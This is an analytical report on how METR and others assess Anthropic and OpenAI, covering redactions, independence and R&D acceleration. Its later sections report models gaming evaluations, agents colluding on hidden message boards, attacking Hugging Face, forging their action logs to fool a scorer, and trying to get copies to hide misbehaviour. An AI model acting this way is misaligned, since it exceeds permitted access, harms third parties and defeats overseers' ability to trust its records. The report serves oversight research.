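Scores can rise while practice remains poor, as in the KwaZulu-Natal hospitals whose infection-control scores rose sharply while most wards still lacked soap. The institute could reduce this risk by giving a policy full marks only when the company publishes evidence of its use, such as the number of concerns staff raised and how the company responded.

Other ratings have similar limits. SaferAI, a non-profit, grades companies' published safety frameworks in more depth, and the institute borrows its indicators. Stanford researchers produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is more modestly named for transparency rather than safety. Public documents are much better evidence of how transparent a company is than of how safe it is.

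### What four companies told METR

METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

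METR could test models itself, which the institute's experts could not do. But it still relied partly on the companies to tell it what people inside them were doing. A false answer would be riskier for a company here than in a public survey, because METR could compare it with the models' behaviour and its other information.

The public learned much less than METR did. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on that.

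Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR names four participants, and readers cannot know whether a fifth began the process and left. If the company with the weakest safeguards was the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is. The AI Safety Index is better in this respect because the institute names the companies that don't answer its survey.

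METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a regulator with time to inspect only one of the four companies would want to know which had the weakest safeguards. Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for fees, whereas METR depends on AI companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next. Still, an assessor that publishes a list of its compromises gives readers a fair chance to take them into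 account.

METR describes the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public should be told. METR may have needed to let companies leave silently to persuade four competitors to take part the first time. Now that they have taken part, it could ask them to agree that it will name any company that leaves.

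METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. A second round could begin to show whether the assessments change what companies do, since METR could check whether each company had fixed the weaknesses described in its private report. But under the same terms, a company that had fixed nothing could withdraw before this became public.

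## METR's assessments of Anthropic

The public learned little about any one company from METR's joint report on four. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more informative because METR usually explains what it saw and what control Anthropic had over the text. Anthropic gave METR more access over time, though the increase was not steady.

### One interview and a useful question

METR's first review covered Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, a 2025 safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, a critique by Anthropic's own staff and samples of test data. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.

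To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. This is a good way to catch false statements, and resembles how the experts at Boeing compared managers' accounts with those of other staff. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers, which is weak evidence that other employees would have agreed.

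METR achieved more with a written follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. If training has taught a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, the reasoning will look safer than the model is. The Future of Life Institute's experts cannot easily ask follow-up questions when they grade a questionnaire.

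Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low and thought Anthropic's redactions to its own public report were reasonable. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor problems. The review clearly improved Anthropic's report, but it is harder to tell whether it improved anything else at the company.

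METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, since parts of the company's argument relied on not having found any worrying ones. Events in 2026 seemed to support this recommendation.

### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk documents in early 2026. One was the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic again shared with METR in unredacted form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

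The other document was the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) was much more critical of this one. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

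METR agreed with the original report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. If it had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. An assessor who only checked whether the conclusion was right would have passed the report and missed METR's more useful finding that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be right.

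Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected changes, and told readers to prefer the first. This was an improvement on 2025, when the published review described an argument that Anthropic had already fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the public version.

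METR had less material for its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

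METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore tell the public that the unpublished evidence was less favorable, which is valuable even without the examples.

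METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every one of these cases where it gave a verdict on the risk. One explanation is that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, which METR could partly check with its own tests. This is simpler than supposing that METR was lenient because it is friendly with Anthropic. Once models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe, METR will no longer be able to rely on their weakness, and its verdict will have to depend on the safeguards it found unconvincing.

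### The transcripts Anthropic had missed

The clearest case of outside review changing what Anthropic knew came about almost by accident. In July 2026, the company disclosed the first three break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed. The models in those tests had also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

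Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth incident itself and might have done so later without any assessor, but preparing a file for an outsider gave it a reason to check that the file was complete. American hospitals also change their behaviour when a survey is coming, though the benefit there seems to fade within weeks. In Anthropic's case the benefit lasts, because the company now knows about the incident and has told the organisation affected.

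The case also reflects badly on Anthropic's detection of incidents. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, more than twice as long as the earliest of the first three incidents did. It happened roughly three months after METR recommended that Anthropic track incidents better. Perhaps Anthropic acted on the advice but did not think to apply it to tests that were supposed to run offline.

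### Eleven weeks on one question

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to deal with one model's problems before a stronger model arrives.

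METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to nearly 140 working days. The three-person teams that inspected hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal spent about nine working days on each, although they had 6,000 criteria to check and METR had essentially one question.

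Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it depended on Anthropic's records of their performance.

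The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
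| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The results ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

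METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the doubling.

The benchmarks alone do not establish that Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR also considered evidence it could not publish when reaching its overall judgement, and even then the team was not unanimous. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with results that are easy to grade, and it is unclear how far the same acceleration extends to messier work.

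The access changed the estimate modestly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that with only the public models, someone could still have argued that one exceptional model explained the whole increase, and that the internal models make this argument hard to maintain. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the people who went inside seem to have changed their minds.

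### Why Anthropic was getting faster

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. By October 2026 it guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The staff interviewed gave conflicting explanations, which is consistent with nobody having coached them. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

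In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff also said that its best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer can write the code for an experiment in an afternoon and then wait a week for the computers to run it, so staff can work much faster without the company progressing much faster. Staff surveys about safety can mislead in the same way.

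### Below two, or about two

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and could compare it with what the company had told the public. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its models now did too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

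The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

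METR was right to object to the public wording. "Less than two" was accurate, since the actual figure was 1.97, but most readers would have taken it to mean something like 1.5. A fact-checker working only from the public version could not have raised this objection, because doing so required seeing the underlying number.

METR's later estimate of "about twice" does not prove the public statement wrong, however, because the two compare different things. METR compared Anthropic's pace now with its pace in an earlier period. Anthropic's statement compared its pace with AI to what it would have been without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that extra help from AI, the pace would now be 1.2 times the old one, so the factor due to AI is

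2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On those numbers, Anthropic's factor was below two, but researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If AI had accounted for a fifth of the old pace, then without any AI the pace today would be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the factor would be exactly two. A small assumption about earlier AI use is therefore enough to change whether the factor is below two.

The answer matters because Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it,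 in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. A company judging its own position has an obvious reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold when the evidence is close, which is a good argument for having an outside assessor judge it too.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the acceleration study, but METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

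Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a study of how to make AI research go faster would help anyone trying to do that, and people worried about safety want to avoid wider acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic would have a commercial motive even if the safety argument were wrong, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

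METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. Lorica points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know METR's opinion on one of the most important questions in the study but cannot judge whether it is well founded. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

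Some people want legislators to see the unredacted report, as a middle course between publishing everything and trusting METR. A UK parliamentary committee asked for it in November 2026. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see it and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. If legislators read it in confidence, its contents would stay hidden from competitors, which would address Anthropic's stated concern. This would help most if the legislators had advisers who could judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly.

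### Six METR staff and the bank examiners

In September 2026, while METR was still working on the acceleration study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He also committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

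Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Giving up the veto is a real concession. Anthropic still had one over a review that METR published five days after the announcement, because the two had agreed on that review under older terms.

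Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison accurately describes where they work but is misleading about their power. American examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records without the bank's consent, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. METR's staff are in the building because Anthropic invited them. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation after a damaging report, METR could tell the public, but nothing in the announced terms would let it stay.

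METR may disclose more than bank examiners do. American banking agencies generally keep their examination reports confidential, so depositors rarely learn what examiners thought of their bank. METR intends to publish its assessments, but how much they contain will depend on how Anthropic uses its right to redact. For the acceleration study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is most of what an assessor learns inside a company. The first report written entirely under the October terms will be a better test of how much METR can disclose.

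### Is METR independent enough?

The sharpest criticism came before the October terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, though some of the reasons given are much stronger than others.

Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the most serious problem, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Even honest people find it unpleasant to accuse their friends of negligence, and tend to give them the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

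METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Gyges argues that this is worth millions of dollars. METR discloses the practice on its website, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's funding update), so it could presumably survive without the free access. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard, but it is less clear that it meets the operational part, since it can't assess Anthropic without Anthropic's permission.

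Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people cannot watch everything that happens there, but the random re-checks in Gujarat suggest that they may not need to. A small team can influence a whole company if it chooses what to examine and the company cannot predict its choice. The team would have little effect if Anthropic could decline awkward requests, as it could during the acceleration study.

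The hardest objection to answer is that METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. It can only publish its findings, and that matters only if readers can act on them.

The best evidence of METR's independence is its written criticism of Anthropic. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate, or written that its models had plausibly already crossed a warning threshold. The acceleration study's headline finding, that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may have welcomed the finding.

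Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, responds to doubts about evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would make it much harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute, and that assessors should first produce evidence about what the companies actually do.

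This is a good standard, and the acceleration study fell well short of it, more because of Anthropic's choices than METR's. Where Anthropic redacted the evidence, readers must again decide whether to trust METR, so its friendships and funding still matter.

### Models and practice

Most of METR's work on Anthropic has examined what the models can do. In its reviews of 2025 and early 2026, METR mainly assessed whether a model was capable of sabotage or of automating research, and whether Anthropic's arguments about this were sound. The review of 20 October covered monitoring, which is done by people at the company, but METR worked from a document. The acceleration study looked closely at how fast Anthropic's staff worked, but did not examine how carefully they worked.

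One exception is an exercise, listed on METR's website, in which METR tried to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. This tested a safeguard directly, much as the colleges in Gujarat tested a chimney. METR's plans have also been broader than its published reviews. In a late 2025 progress report, it said it wanted to assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of one model at a time (METR, 2025).

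Amodei's commitment goes further still, because it calls for assessors to verify safety practices. To do that, METR would need to talk to many more people than the roughly fifteen it interviewed at Anthropic for the acceleration study. The panel on BP's refineries, together with the panel's staff, interviewed more than 700 people, and the experts at Boeing held over 250 interviews. EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, another possible evaluator of Anthropic, as saying that access matters, but so do the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

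METR came closest to asking about safety culture in 2025, when it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. It could have given the same answer whether nothing was wrong or employees were afraid to speak. METR's six staff could start to distinguish between these possibilities by asking fifty employees in private.

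## Outside assessors at OpenAI

METR has also assessed OpenAI's models, usually by testing them shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the investigation showed how much this kind of testing can miss. By November OpenAI had agreed to let in outsiders from four organisations, though on narrower terms than Anthropic gave METR.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release

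In June 2026 METR evaluated a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could remotely use the finished model and a version without the usual guardrails, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to the questionnaire METR had used for its report on four companies.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

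| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

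OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR rightly told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

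METR saw the model cheat during the evaluation, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to hide it. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these fairly open misdeeds, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

That inference works only if serious misbehaviour is about as easy to see as minor misbehaviour, but a model seeking power would have more reason to hide what it was doing. METR recognised part of this problem, saying it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. It added that nobody could rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

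### What the agents did in July

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to 26 June. On the same day, agents inside OpenAI found out how to get full administrator access to Artifactory, the internal repository they installed software from. They were already using Artifactory to leave each other messages, and agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

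In its evaluation, METR praised OpenAI's monitoring and did not mention the boards. The monitoring may have missed them, OpenAI may not have told METR about them, or METR may have known but been unable to publish it. Readers could not tell from the evaluation which of these had happened.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the main account of what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to hack in the prescribed way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

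Some agents noticed traces of others in Artifactory and set up a new message board there. About 1,200 agents joined it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran their own code on its servers. They were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical.

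The agents also tampered with the evidence. They believed the scorer would read the records of their actions to look for cheating, a check that OpenAI had apparently not implemented. So they developed a way to make the records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler fakes. Logs are normally a good check on what people say about their work, but an assessor at an AI company also has to check whether the agents have altered them.

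### What it took to find out

Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected separate agents to form large teams like this. She had seen public reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, but thought they might be a garbled account of something more ordinary.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in total, and they revised their report substantially after each return. At first they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 records from a broader search, including some they already had. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to their senders, and from this estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. American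 hospitals chose most of the patient records that accreditors read, and a similar check would have shown the accreditors what they were missing.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators acknowledged that it might have lied to them or described the other agents too charitably, and that they might not have noticed. They spot-checked its work and found errors.

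Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the incident. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk depends on the company's procedures and norms as well as on the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

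The first reason clearly applies here, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nobody testing products before release would have seen it. Still, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had detected the tendency to cheat, though it could not have shown what that tendency would lead to when thousands of agents shared a software repository. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be one of the evaluators inside AI companies, but the facts support the argument anyway.

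### The models and the company

The investigation found that the models cheated when a task was impossible, helped other agents do the same and carried on when they recognised that they were doing wrong. It revealed much less about the people who ran the models, because its terms excluded most of that subject.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, how OpenAI had investigated it or what OpenAI planned to change. The scope also excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider one extra question, whether the design of the hacking exercises had contributed. The question was worth asking, and the answer was yes, but it directed attention to the exercises instead of OpenAI's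 supervision of them.

Some facts about OpenAI's safety practice came out anyway. OpenAI connected agents to a repository that did not separate its users, even though it wanted to keep those agents apart. It gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days, and switched off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking. Switching those filters off is reasonable when testing how well a model can hack, but it makes isolation more important.

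None of this establishes that OpenAI has a poor safety culture. A careful engineer could have overlooked how the repository worked. To judge the culture, an assessor would need to know whether anyone had noticed the message boards in May, whom they told, and whether a deadline affected the response. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but those conversations were about the agents' behaviour and the data.

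Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's separate report notably short of reflection on decisions and safety culture. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but stood by their conclusions.

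### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms of the others.

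| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
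| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second study, agreed in outline, would test its monitors | Samples of the model at different stages, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models, selected tests, many records of past runs and safety case documents | A report with redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
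| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to help monitor and debug training | Model internals | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's task comes closest to measuring how well OpenAI catches problems, because it includes looking for failures that existing tests and monitors missed. Suppose METR searched a random sample of records and found 40 failures, of which OpenAI's monitors had already flagged 30. The monitors would be missing about a quarter of the failures METR can find. The true share missed would be higher if METR and the monitors overlooked the same subtle cases. American state inspectors checked hospital accreditors in a similar way until CMS ended their re-surveys.

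Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because one such model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

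Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work. An outsider who mainly helps the company's researchers is more like a consultant than an auditor.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment, the most clearly structured, will examine four claims about subversion. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes subversion as a model undermining the mechanisms meant to align or control it or its successors.

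**Training did not incentivise subversion.** The evidence includes training data, records of changes made during training, and copies of the model from different stages. Apollo Research could look for cases where a model earned a good score by deceiving its scorer. For example, if agents in training did better because of the secret message boards, training may have taught them to use such boards. Companies guard this material closely, but Apollo argues that an outsider can review it and report only the conclusion. That would protect OpenAI's secrets, but readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement.

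**Strong tests do not elicit subversion.** Apollo can read OpenAI's test results and run its own tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the results are weaker evidence if the model recognises the tests. This is a practical concern because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about how it was being evaluated.

**Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Here the evidence comes from OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. One counterexample would refute the claim, but finding none proves little unless the search was large. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no subversion. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be

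(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. Apollo could then be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If OpenAI's staff started a million agent sessions a month, that would still allow up to 1,000 attempts. Reading only flagged records would be worse, because it would reveal nothing about what the monitors missed.

This claim also depends on what counts as subversion. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR in June, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Many people would already call that subversion. Apollo should settle the definition before it sees the records, so that nobody can narrow it to exclude an awkward case.

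**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Apollo can examine the monitors and test them on models that it has prompted to misbehave. The other claims depend on this one, just as much of Anthropic's safety case depends on its models being bad at hiding their plans. The claim needs real scrutiny because three former OpenAI safety researchers wrote in October that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

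### What staff may tell the assessors

Apollo may talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can publish a finding based on what they say only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI first formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A sensible reason for this rule is that an engineer chatting over lunch may misremember a date or repeat a rumour, and a published error could damage OpenAI unfairly. Facts such as when a monitor stopped working are also fairly easy to confirm from records.

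The rule works badly for findings about culture. Suppose that 15 of 20 researchers told Apollo they would be afraid to ask for a delay to a launch. The logs wouldn't show that fear, so Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. A company with a healthy culture might agree, but it would have fewer problems like this to report. The panel that studied BP's refineries faced no such condition when it reported distrust of managers at three of them.

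OpenAI also restricts which employees can talk freely to assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager would probably not approach Apollo on those terms. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but this does not give those people any privacy.

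Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors could learn from those messages how the company handled a conflict between safety and a deadline, without any employee having to risk describing it.

### The September pledge

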